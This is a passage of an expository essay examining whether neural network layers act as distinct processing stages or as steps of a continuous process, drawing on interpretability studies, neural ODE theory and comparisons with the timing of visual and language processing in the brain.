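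All three definitions locate a change in the state or in the prediction read from it, but none tests whether a layer used what an earlier layer computed. Layer 62 might depend entirely on layer 61 even if the top five tokens had stopped changing by layer 60.

Early readouts can also exaggerate what added depth contributes. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studies a model that applies its reasoning layers eight times. Predictions read out after one application are 56% accurate, and accuracy rises steadily to 66% after all eight. But based on controlled comparisons, the paper attributes most of this improvement to something other than genuine depth.

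Averaging over whole answers may hide an effect of difficulty. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, 2026) gave models stories about families, in which each extra relationship adds a step, and asked for a one-word answer such as "grandson". In most of the smaller models, correct answers began to appear at the same layer regardless of the number of steps. In several of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B, they began to appear several layers earlier for the easier stories.

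Curth and colleagues also ran pairs of stories that differed in one relationship and copied states from one run into the other to see when information about the relationship reached the final token. Models generally used more layers to do this when the chain was longer. The researchers call the evidence for pretrained models limited, but it was clearer for models they trained further on the task.

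### Why a low score need not mean unused layers

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define effective depth by how similar a network's states are to one another:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(L - k)\,\hat\varrho(k)}$$

L is the number of layers, and ϱ̂(k) is the average similarity between states k layers apart. Two states are similar if they arrange a collection of texts in much the same pattern. The effective depth would be L if all the states were unrelated and 1 if they were all the same. Models with at least seven billion parameters had 32 to 64 layers but effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30.

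The residual stream gives a low score even when every layer does entirely different work, because each state contains all the earlier updates. A low score therefore doesn't show that nearly every layer is wasted. In a two-layer network with unrelated updates of equal size, the first state is one update and the second is the sum of both. Their similarity is 1/2, so the effective depth is 4 / (2 + 2 × 1/2) = 4/3. With L such layers, the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2.

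Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below even this reference value. Gahtan and colleagues tested several explanations and traced most of the gap to correlated updates, where different layers' updates vary from text to text in similar ways. The gap does not measure how many layers are unused. They also calculated the score for networks with random weights. As a fraction of the number of layers, OLMo-2-13B scored 0.029 both before and after training, and no model's score differed by more than 0.018 between the two. By contrast, the connected component at order 6 grew 14-fold to 64-fold in the models that Kim and Lim studied. The similarity score mostly reflects how a residual stream accumulates updates, so it is weak evidence of whether the layers have learned to depend on one another.

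Some layers may be similar because they separately estimate the same thing. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the first and last layers of Pythia-410M rotate the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers rotate it by much smaller angles that are similar to one another. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer rotates it less. Using results from about 200 trained models, they also estimated that the part of the prediction error due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. They conclude that most layers reduce error by averaging, just as averaging repeated measurements does.

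Even when turns are small and two layers do similar work, the second can still respond to what the first has done. In the same model, Kim and Lim found that the connected component of two neighboring layers was typically 62% as large as the second layer's update.

### Four proposed stages and guess-then-refine

If later layers refine what earlier ones prepare, a network's computation may happen in stages. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 12 to 48 layers.

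| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines pieces of words into words and names | Attention favors the previous five tokens, and removing the first layer ruins the predictions |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about meaning and facts | Simple classifiers extract more information from the state, but the logit lens shows little progress toward a prediction |
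| Prediction ensembling | Converts this information into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear about halfway up and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover information and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that different kinds of token may progress through them differently. The evidence is also stronger for some stages than for others. For the third stage, they showed that a classifier predicts the ending "-ing" better from several neurons than from any single one. This shows that the information is spread across neurons, but not that the network combines it as votes.

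In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) give a simpler account, which they call guess-then-refine. They use the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained adjustment for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer and about a third of the time at the end. By the last layer, about 80% of these early predictions had changed.

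The word "guess" may overstate what the early layers do. A tuned lens learns to match the model's final predictions, so when a state holds little information about the context, the lens does best by predicting common tokens. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens was biased by training one with far fewer updates from the most common token, and that token still dominated its predictions. This supports their view that early states contain little information about the context, but it doesn't show that the network produces a guess that later layers work on.

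Their experiment on multiple-choice questions provides better evidence of a sequence. They took the state at the answer position while the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and copied it into a run where the model had to answer A, B, C or D. The model still chose a letter when they copied an early layer's state, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied a later one. So from some layer on, the state determines which set of answers the model will choose from, and later layers don't undo this. The layer where the answers switched closely matched the tuned lens's estimate.

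The timing varies with the token, so a single boundary at a fixed layer would not fit every case. In Pythia-6.9B, words like "the" first reached the top of the ranking around layer 5, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. For facts with three-token answers, the first token reached the top around layer 27 and the third around layer 12. The third token is easier to predict once the model has written the first two, as with "City" after "New York".

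The four stages look more like a useful summary of certain language models than a universal sequence. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) instead describes three stages, in which layers mix information between tokens, compress it and then refine the prediction. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) also finds stages in models for tabular data, but they overlap and occur in different places.

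### What would make a stage boundary real

A boundary should mark a change in what the network does, not only in what researchers can read from its states. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a model that has to infer how expert a partner is. A classifier decoded the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but interventions affected the model's behavior only from about layer 36. A boundary at layer 8 would therefore mark when the information became readable, long before the model acted on it.

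The later stage should also need what the earlier one produces. Otherwise, the two would be separate activities that happen to run in order. Connected components could test this, since layers on opposite sides of a real boundary should have a substantial connected component. Kim and Lim's measurements aren't enough to determine this for the proposed stages, because a stage can be much longer than six layers.

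Detokenization comes closest to passing both tests. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that a model normally receives whole into two pieces. Llama2-7B reassembled "po" and "or" into "poor", but failed with "err" and "or". Busigin and Pinter then copied the attention output at layer 1 from successful runs into failed ones with the same second piece. On average, this moved the failed run 53% of the way toward representing the successful run's word. The same kind of change had about an eighth as much effect on ordinary two-word phrases.

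They next compared words that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output now had almost no effect (1%), whereas copying the feedforward network's output moved the result 53% of the way. Attention brings information from the first piece, and the feedforward network combines it with the second. This sequence has productive continuity, because the feedforward network depends on attention's output.

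But the boundary between the two steps falls inside a layer. Across the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the whole process took one to ten layers, depending mainly on how the model represents token positions. A stage can therefore be real without corresponding to a single layer or any fixed number of layers.

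## Deciding whether layers are distinct stages or steps of a continuous process

Layers might sample a process that changes smoothly with depth, as the frames of a film sample a ball's continuous fall. A boundary between two layers would then not mark any division in the computation. Filming the ball at 48 frames per second instead of 24 would show the same fall, and a network with 48 layers could likewise follow the same process as one with 24, in smaller steps.

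### A residual layer as an Euler step

The idea comes from a resemblance between a residual layer and the simplest way of solving a differential equation. An ordinary differential equation, or ODE, gives the rate at which a state h changes:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = F(h, t)$$

To find where h ends up, Euler's method computes the rate at the current point, assumes that the rate stays the same for a short stretch Δt, and moves h accordingly:

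$$h(t + \Delta t) \approx h(t) + \Delta t\, F\big(h(t), t\big)$$

With Δt = 1, this is the formula for a layer that adds an update F to the residual stream, where t is the layer number.

The equation dh/dt = −h is a simple example. If h starts at 1, its exact value after one unit of t is about 0.368. Each of four Euler steps of size 1/4 multiplies h by 0.75.

| Euler steps | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
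| 1 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.002 |

In *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, Weinan E (2017) suggested building learning systems out of continuous equations and described residual networks as discrete versions of them. In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, Haber and Ruthotto (2017) included the step size in the layer's formula, partly to keep very deep networks stable. Steps that are too large can make a state grow without limit even if the equation would shrink it. For dh/dt = −h, for example, each step of size 3 multiplies h by −2. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) replaced the fixed list of layers with a neural ODE, in which a network computes F and a standard equation solver integrates it.

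### How a solver chooses its steps

The solver evaluates F at as many points as it needs to keep the estimated error within a tolerance that the user sets. One simple method is to take a step, then cover the same stretch again in two half steps. If the two results differ by too much, the solver tries a smaller step.

Some inputs need more steps than others because F changes faster along their paths. Take dh/dt = −h² and a step of 0.1. From h = 0.1, one full step and two half steps both give about 0.099, so the solver can accept the step. From h = 10, the full step gives 0 and the two half steps give 3.75, so the solver has to use a smaller step.

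Chen and colleagues say that it isn't clear how to define the depth of a neural ODE. They treat the nearest equivalent, the number of times the solver evaluates F, as an implicit number of layers. This number depends on the input, it rose during training, and a user can change it after training by changing the solver's tolerance. When they replaced the six residual blocks of a small network for reading handwritten digits with a neural ODE, the error rate was 0.42%, against 0.41% for the original. The number of steps in a neural ODE doesn't seem to be part of its mechanism.

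If ordinary layers were steps of a continuous process, adding more of them would only make the result more accurate. *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow* (2025) states that in stable networks that approximate an ODE, depth refines the approximation without enlarging the range of functions the network can compute. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k for k Euler layers. Liu and colleagues found a similar inverse relation between depth and error in language models, but they attribute it to many similar layers averaging out their errors. The rate alone therefore can't show whether layers are approximating an ODE or averaging out errors.

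### The refinement test

*Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) argues that if a residual network is analogous to a numerical solver, taking smaller steps should barely change its result.

Ott, Hennig and colleagues applied this test to neural ODEs in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020). They trained models with various fixed step sizes, then ran them with finer steps or more accurate solvers. Models trained with coarse steps became much less accurate. Models trained with steps below a critical size, which differed between datasets, did not show this drop. The pattern held for handwritten digits, the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and two artificial datasets.

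Solving the equation more accurately can give worse answers because training adjusts F until the computed result is right, and that result includes the solver's errors. Suppose a model has to turn 1 into 0 and trains with a single solver step. It could learn dh/dt = −h, which gives exactly 0 in one step but 0.368 when solved exactly. E had already remarked that solving the equation accurately was not the main concern, since what matters in machine learning is how well the model fits the data.

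Good performance is therefore no evidence of a continuous process. When Ott and colleagues tested each model with the step size it had trained on, accuracy did not clearly depend on that size. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves that for any desired accuracy, there is a network that keeps that accuracy at every step size below some threshold. The theorem shows only that such a network exists, and the paper warns that a trained model may overfit the steps used in training.

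The test is also somewhat lenient if it only checks accuracy, because a classifier can give the same label to slightly different final states. And a model that passes need not follow the process over time that produced its data. In one artificial dataset, a particle rolls with friction through a landscape with three valleys, and the model must predict where it will stop from its starting position and velocity. In the true equation, each valley has a resting point that draws particles in. The trained model's equation had no such points and just pushed the three groups of particles toward different regions.

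### The crossing argument

A continuous process can't produce some functions, at least in one dimension. If an ODE sent 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, the paths of h over t would have to meet, because both are continuous and the one that starts above ends below. Once they met, they would have the same state at the same t, so the equation would keep them together and they couldn't end in different places. (This assumes that F doesn't change too abruptly with h.) *Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) uses this argument to prove that no such ODE exists. It also reports that a neural ODE trained on the task sent every input to zero, the best compromise it could reach. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) gives the same result for the function that sends every x to −x.

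A single residual layer can easily move two points past each other. If its update is −2x, then x + (−2x) = −x, so points at 1 and −1 swap places. This layer has the form of one Euler step of size 1 for dh/dt = −2h, but taking smaller steps changes even the sign of the result. Starting from 1, one full step gives −1, two half steps give 0, and four quarter steps give 0.0625, while the exact solution at t = 1 is about 0.135.

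Paths can cross because the steps are too large. In Ott and colleagues' experiments with the rolling particle, paths crossed in a model trained with steps of 1/8 but were smooth and stayed apart in one trained with steps of 1/256.

The argument has little force against large networks, though. With a second dimension, a point can travel from 1 to −1 in a half circle around zero, and *Augmented Neural ODEs* gives models extra dimensions for this reason. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) adds that if F varies with t, paths in two or more dimensions may pass through the same point at different values of t. A transformer's residual stream has a thousand dimensions or more, so there is plenty of room for such paths. But in any number of dimensions, an ODE of this kind still can't merge two different states into one, whereas a layer with the update −x maps every state to zero.

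### Filling the gaps between layers

A neural ODE defines F for every t, so it can be run with finer steps. An ordinary network has weights for layers 5 and 6 but none for layer 5.5, so someone who wants to compare it with a continuous process has to decide what happens between the layers.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, consider two natural ways to make a continuous version of a layered network. One slides gradually from each layer's weights to the next layer's, and the other does the same with the layers' updates. The choice matters in their example, where the weights of N layers alternate between 1 and −1 and each layer adds the square of its weight, divided by N. The network therefore adds 1 in total. If the weight slides between 1 and −1, it passes through 0, where the update vanishes. Its square averages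 1/3 along the way, so the continuous version adds only 1/3, however many layers there are. If the update slides instead, it stays constant, and the continuous version adds exactly 1.

A list of layers therefore doesn't determine a single continuous process. One can always draw some smooth curve through a sequence of states, so the resemblance to Euler's method proves very little by itself. Treating the layers as steps of a continuous process is informative only if neighboring layers are so similar that it hardly matters how one fills the gaps between them.

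A network's layers don't necessarily act as steps of a continuous process, even when there are many of them. Sander and colleagues trained two 300-layer residual networks, each to compute a function of a single number. The paths of inputs through the layers were smooth and didn't cross in the network that learned x²/2, but they were jagged and crossed in the one that learned −x²/2, which reverses the order of positive inputs.

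When layers share the same weights, the weights don't change from one layer to the next, and networks of this kind did well on a refinement test. Sander and colleagues trained image networks with shared weights within each section, then copied the weights into deeper networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.25% before the change and stayed above 94.5%. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, it was 73.1% before and stayed above 72%. But an ordinary 101-layer network reached 77.8% on ImageNet, so sharing weights lowered accuracy.

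Another test is to reconstruct earlier states from later ones, which a continuous process allows. Four Euler steps for dh/dt = −h take 1 to 0.316, and four steps back return it to 0.77. With ten smaller steps each way over the same interval, it returns to 0.90. Sander and colleagues tried this kind of reconstruction to save memory in training. It worked in very deep networks but failed in a 23-block section of a standard 101-layer network trained on ImageNet. The failure is evidence that the steps were too large, but not that neighboring layers differed, because the reconstruction error depends mainly on how large the updates are and how sharply they change with the state.

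### Whether training produces smooth weights

*On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) calls neural ODEs the continuous limit of residual networks. Trained networks approach this limit only under particular conditions. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Cohen, Cont and colleagues trained residual networks of many depths, up to 10,321 layers, and found that how the weights varied across layers depended on the type of network.

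Cohen and colleagues found that with the smooth activation function tanh, the weights formed a smooth curve across layers. The equation they approached differed from the usual neural ODE because its rate was linear in the state, and long chains of linear steps can be shortened. With the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so has a sharp corner, the weights jumped irregularly from one layer to the next. Removing these jumps and keeping only the smooth trend raised the training error about tenfold, so the jumps were not just noise.

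Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 8 to 121 layers, fitted neither pattern. Their largest weights hardly shrank as the networks got deeper, although they would have to shrink if each layer took a smaller step.

The irregular case resembles a random walk. If each of L layers gives the state an independent random push, the pushes partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of L. Dividing each push by √L therefore keeps the total at a steady size, whereas dividing by L, as Euler's method does, would make it vanish in a very deep network. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that, with the √L scaling, networks with independent random weights approach a stochastic differential equation, in which random pushes move the state along a continuous but jagged path. Cont, Rossier and Xu (2022), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks*, also find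 that the limit may be an ODE, a stochastic equation or neither.

A jagged path is continuous, but that does little to support the view of layers as frames of a film. A layer halfway between layers 5 and 6 would need its own update, which neither neighbor determines. In the ReLU networks, each layer evidently contained information that couldn't be inferred from the layers around it.

Whether layers approximate a continuous process also depends on the starting weights. Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, prove that if a suitable network starts training as an approximation to an ODE, it remains one. The difference between neighboring layers' weights stays below a constant divided by the number of layers. The proof requires a smooth activation function (such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU) and updates divided by the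 number of layers, which most networks in use don't have. They then trained image networks on CIFAR-10, starting either with the same random weights in every layer or with independent ones.

| Activation function | Starting weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
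| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Only the least accurate of these four networks had smooth weights. Networks usually start with independent weights, so an ordinary network probably doesn't become a smooth process by itself.

Marion and colleagues judged smoothness roughly, by looking at plots of a few randomly chosen weights. This method can also miss similarity between layers, because reordering the hidden units inside a layer changes its weights without changing what it computes. Two layers can therefore do nearly the same thing with weights that look unrelated. A better test would compare the updates the layers compute.

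### Transformers as moving particles

Recent theory extends the continuous reading to transformers. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) treats tokens as particles that move as a depth variable s goes from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{dx_i}{ds} = \Phi_s[\mu(s)]\big(x_i(s)\big)$$

Here x_i is the state of token i, μ(s) describes the states of all the tokens at depth s, and Φ_s is the attention layer at that depth. Attention makes each token's velocity depend on the states of the others. The layers form a continuum, and the transformer as a whole maps the tokens' initial states to their final ones.

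*A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) compares a continuous model with one that has a finite number of layers. Under certain assumptions, the gap between them is bounded in much the same way as the error of Euler's method. To fill the space between layers, the paper holds each layer's weights fixed over a short interval of t, then switches to the next layer's. The state in this version changes continuously, but the rule governing it still changes abruptly at every layer boundary, so someone who thinks each layer is a distinct stage could accept this kind of continuity.

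Such results concern what happens as the number of layers grows and each layer's step shrinks, but a transformer in use has a fixed number of layers and takes full-sized steps. Jiang and colleagues treat its forward pass as Euler's method with a step of 1. *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* (2025) does the same, and uses the differential equation to define networks with fewer layers. This is useful for designing training methods, but it doesn't show that the steps are small enough for the equation to describe the model.

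Garcia's worst-case estimates of how strongly layers react to changes in their input suggest that the steps are often too large to approximate a continuous process well. Even deep in GPT-2 Medium, where the estimate is only about 0.75, a step of 1 could be too coarse. If a layer's update is −0.75h, one full step takes h from 1 to 0.25 and two half steps take it to 0.39, while the exact continuous solution is 0.47.

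Replacing a layer with its neighbor is a rough test of smoothness, because neighbors should be nearly interchangeable if they sample the same smooth process. By this test, Garcia's results suggest smoothness in most of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 Medium, but not at the start of GPT-2 Medium or between layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B. The finding that neighboring layers nearly commute is weaker evidence, since small updates can commute even when they do different things.

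The best evidence for the film analogy may be Csordás and colleagues' finding that the states of a 28-layer model best predict those of a 48-layer model at the same relative depth. The larger model could be following the same process in smaller steps or spreading the same few distinct stages over more layers, and the comparison doesn't show which. A smooth process seems to be a plausible approximation for the middle layers of some transformers but a poor one for their first layers.

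### Why the equation's t need not be time

Even a network that passed every refinement test would not have timing in the ordinary sense. In *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, Zednik (2011) compares the mathematics of differential equations to a language, where the meaning of a statement depends on how people interpret its terms. One example is a model of infants who keep reaching for the place where they previously found a toy. In this model, t is the time in which the infant acts, and the terms stand for influences on the reach, such as what the infant has just seen and what it remembers from earlier trials. Zednik argues that such equations can describe a mechanism's parts and operations.

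In a neural ODE for classifying images, t stands for depth. Sander and colleagues use two continuous variables, s for depth and t for training progress, and neither is the clock time of a forward pass.

The scale of t can be changed without changing the output if the rate of change is adjusted to match. The equation dh/dt = −h takes h from 1 to 0.368 over one unit of t, and dh/dt = −10h does the same over a tenth of a unit. Haber and Ruthotto accordingly say that the length of the interval and the size of the weights both control a network's depth. Stretching some parts of the interval more than others also preserves the order of the states and the output, provided F is adjusted to compensate. Rescaling the rates in a circadian clock like this would change the phenomenon.

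In a continuous model of depth, the distances between times that van Gelder asked for are only a convention unless someone ties t to events outside the model. Chen and colleagues do this in another of their models, which handles data that arrive at irregular times, such as a patient's medical records. There, the gap between t = 2 and t = 5 stands for a real interval between measurements. Nothing comparable fixes the distance between layers 2 and 5 of a transformer.

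### What a continuous process would do to the stages

If layers sampled a smooth process, a network could still meet the criteria of order and productive continuity, because earlier states would bring about later ones. But its layers would be stages only for convenience, like the numbered steps biologists use to describe the opening of a sodium channel, because the designer's choice of depth would determine where the boundaries fell.

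A continuous process can still have turning points. The rolling particle moves smoothly, but once it no longer has enough energy to leave its valley, its resting place is settled. The meaning of an ambiguous word might settle in the same way partway through a network. That would be a good place to draw a boundary, but its depth could differ for every input.

A failed refinement test shows that the particular steps matter to the result, so the number of layers isn't just a choice of precision. But it doesn't show that every layer is a stage. In Cohen and colleagues' ReLU networks, the irregular differences between layers mattered a great deal, but an individual layer might have had no more of a distinct function than a single step in a random walk.

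## Comparing network depth with time in the visual cortex

When someone looks at a photograph, signals from the eye reach V1, the first area of visual cortex, and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of activity reflects which object is in view. These areas, called the ventral stream, form a hierarchy, as a network's layers do, but researchers can also measure in milliseconds when each area responds. The ventral stream therefore has the rate and duration that layers seem to lack.

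### The feedforward sweep and recurrent processing

The feedforward sweep is the first passage of signals up this hierarchy. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, put an upper limit on the time recognition needs. Participants saw an unfamiliar photograph for 20 milliseconds and had to decide whether it contained an animal. Reaction times include the time needed to make the response, so Thorpe and colleagues recorded electrical signals from the brain. About 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, a signal emerged at the front of the head only on trials where participants had to hold back a response. The brain must have distinguished photographs with animals from those without by then.

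Practice doesn't seem to shorten this time. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on the same photographs for three weeks and found that the participants categorized new photographs just as fast. They concluded that the process has a number of stages that cannot be compressed. The result would also fit a process that could work with fewer stages but has extra ones that practice can't remove.

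Newell pointed out that the known duration of a process limits how many steps it can have. *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that successive stages of the ventral stream are 10 to 15 milliseconds apart. At that rate, at most 10 to 15 stages fit into 150 milliseconds.

Signals also travel sideways within an area and back down from higher areas to lower ones. Processing that depends on these lateral and feedback signals is called recurrent. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has at least one non-feedforward connection running parallel to it. In 2000, Lamme and Roelfsema described feedforward and recurrent processing as distinct modes of vision. Kar and colleagues cite them for the expectation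 that recurrence matters most late in the brain's response. *Multimodal EEG–MRI Neuroimaging in Schizophrenia* summarizes Lamme's view that recurrent interactions make vision sensitive to context as well as to the stimulus.

However, the two modes overlap in time. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* notes that feedback can affect the area immediately below in as little as 10 milliseconds, so some feedback could arrive while the first sweep is still on its way up.

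Changing the timing of what people see also changes how the brain processes it. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports an experiment in which people viewed images in rapid succession. When each image appeared for less time, the first wave of brain activity peaked earlier, apparently because the next image cut it short. But information about the object's category peaked later. The researchers suggest that recurrent activity needed extra time to make up for the weaker initial response.

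This experiment changed how long the input lasted, not how fast the neurons worked, so it isn't quite like halving a rate in the circadian clock. But it suggests that visual recognition meets the strong form of the criterion for rate and duration, because timing affects what happens and not just when the answer arrives. An ordinary image network has no equivalent, because its input is a fixed grid of numbers with no duration.

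### Matching layers to milliseconds

Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics of human visual object recognition*, tested whether the order of a network's layers matches the order of events in the brain. They trained an eight-layer network to recognize objects, then showed 118 new photographs to the network and to 15 people. They recorded the people's brain activity every millisecond with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields around the head.

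A layer's state and an MEG recording are too different to compare directly, so Cichy and colleagues compared which photographs had similar effects on each. For each of the 6,903 possible pairs of the 118 photographs, they measured how much a layer's two states differed and how accurately a classifier could use the MEG signal at a given moment to tell the photographs apart. The two sets of measurements will be correlated if, for example, both distinguish cats from cars but not cats from dogs. The layer's peak latency is the moment when this correlation is highest.

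The peaks fell between about 100 and 160 milliseconds, and later layers tended to peak later. The rank correlation between layer number and latency was 0.35, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly. The relationship was weak and slightly negative within the first four layers, so most of the agreement came from the last four.

Cichy and colleagues repeated the test on networks with the same architecture but different training.

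| Network | Correlation between layer number and latency |
|---|---|
| Trained to recognize objects | 0.35 |
| Trained to recognize scenes | 0.44 |
| Trained on photographs with random labels | −0.01 |
| Trained to classify noise | −0.04 |
| Untrained, with random weights | −0.6 |

All five networks compute layer 1 before layer 8. If the correlation reflected when the layers run, it should have been about the same for all five. But in the untrained network, later layers resembled earlier brain activity. The correlation therefore depends on what the layers represent, which training changes, and not on the order in which they run. Cichy and colleagues themselves write that their network has a strict sequence but "does not model time".

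The match is incomplete even after suitable training. Greene and Hansen (2018), in *Shared spatiotemporal category representations in biological and artificial deep neural networks*, compared an image network with electrical recordings from across the scalp. Early layers best explained the first 200 milliseconds of activity at every electrode, and later activity at most of them. Later activity corresponded to the network's last layers only over the right side of the back of the head.

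### Language models and the timing of words

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger match between depth and time for language. Nine people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers gave a transcript to GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model. They used each layer's state for a word to try to predict the activity at each electrode at many delays before and after the word began, and noted which delay gave the best prediction.

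In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, later layers were best at predicting later activity, with a correlation of 0.85 between layer number and delay. The correlation was above 0.9 in two other language areas. But the middle superior temporal gyrus, which is closer to where the brain first processes sound, showed no clear order. These results are for words the model had predicted correctly, though the pattern also held for other words and for the model Llama 2.

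Goldstein and colleagues considered a less interesting explanation, that early layers might mostly represent the previous word, late layers the current one, and middle layers a mixture of the two. To test this, they replaced the middle layers with simple blends of the first and last layers. The real layers matched the brain's timing significantly better than the blends, so the intermediate computations seem to contribute to the match.

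We can also learn little about duration from the match. In the temporal pole, an area at the front of the temporal lobe, the best delay was about −100 milliseconds for layer 1 and 400 milliseconds for layer 48. The layers spread over a significantly shorter span in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, so the same 48 layers line up with half a second in one area and less in another. The negative delay means that layer 1 matched brain activity from before the word began, even though the model runs layer 1 only after receiving the word. The researchers suggest that the brain was predicting the word or still processing the ones before it.

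### The error of reading duration into a correlation

A correlation between layer number and latency shows only that the two sequences have a similar order. The main mistake people can make with these experiments is to infer from it that layers take time, or that depth is a kind of time. The order of chapters in a history book correlates with the dates of the events they describe, but a chapter doesn't take as long to read as the events took to happen.

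By design, the statistics don't measure duration. If four successive layers have peak latencies of 100, 110, 120 and 130 milliseconds, the rank correlation between latency and layer number is 1. It would still be 1 if the latencies were 100, 101, 102 and 900 milliseconds. The ordinary correlation that Goldstein and colleagues mainly use is sensitive to uneven spacing, but neither correlation would change if every latency were ten times as long.

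A matching order also does not establish productive continuity. Two systems might both start with edges and end with objects but get from one to the other in different ways. The experiments provide some evidence that trained networks and brains go through similar intermediate results in a similar order. That is a notable finding about what the layers represent, but it does not help answer the question of rate and duration.

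### Images that take the brain longer

Recognition time also varies from image to image. Kar and colleagues looked for photographs and computer-made images that were easy for people and monkeys but hard for AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network. Out of 1,320 images, they found 266 of these "challenge" images and 149 "control" images that were about equally easy for the animals and the network.

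They then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys. For every 10-millisecond window, they trained a classifier to identify the object from the activity at these sites. An image's solution time was the moment when the classifier became as accurate as the monkeys. The median was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images.

IT began to respond to both groups of images at almost exactly the same time, so a slow start doesn't explain the delay. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds after the researchers adjusted the images to have similar contrast and other basic properties. Something happened in the extra time that made the object easier to identify. If stages are 10 to 15 milliseconds apart, 30 milliseconds is enough for at least two more.

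Kar and colleagues used backward masking to test whether this extra processing was recurrent. In backward masking, a second image, the mask, appears as soon as the first one disappears. The mask is supposed to disrupt signals returning from higher areas while leaving the first sweep mostly intact. The monkeys did worse on challenge images than on control images when the mask came early, and the gap vanished when the first image was visible for 267 milliseconds. This result is expected if challenge images need recurrent processing. But an earlier mask also gave the monkeys less time to see the image, which might hurt performance on harder images for other reasons.

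Interfering with the brain directly gives stronger evidence. Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to inactivate parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area outside the ventral stream that might send signals back to IT. According to the highlights of their paper, which Neuroscience News reprinted in *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, the inactivation made objects harder to identify from IT activity specifically for images with late solutions. The monkeys' performance also suffered more on those images. An area that receives signals only after they have passed through other areas therefore helps determine IT's later activity.

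### Activity that runs against the hierarchy

Recurrence can also reverse the order in which information appears. Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics of the human visual system*, recorded MEG from 15 people who looked at 92 images, and estimated activity in low, intermediate and high visual areas. Simple features appeared in the low areas after about 40 milliseconds. But the difference between animate and inanimate objects peaked in the high areas at about 160 milliseconds, before it peaked in the intermediate areas at about 260 milliseconds.

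A forward pass can't do this, because no signal travels from later layers back to earlier ones. Kietzmann and colleagues write that standard feedforward networks "do not express any dynamics", because each layer produces one state and passes it on.

For a fairer test of feedforward networks, they built versions in which each unit could gradually increase its activity over several time steps. They compared these with recurrent networks of a similar size, which also had sideways and downward connections, and trained both kinds to reproduce the brain data. On images not used in training, the recurrent networks tracked the changing strength of the brain's distinctions much better. In the highest areas, the correlation was 0.97 for the recurrent networks and 0.47 for the feedforward ones. So letting a feedforward network's activity build up over time isn't enough to match the brain.

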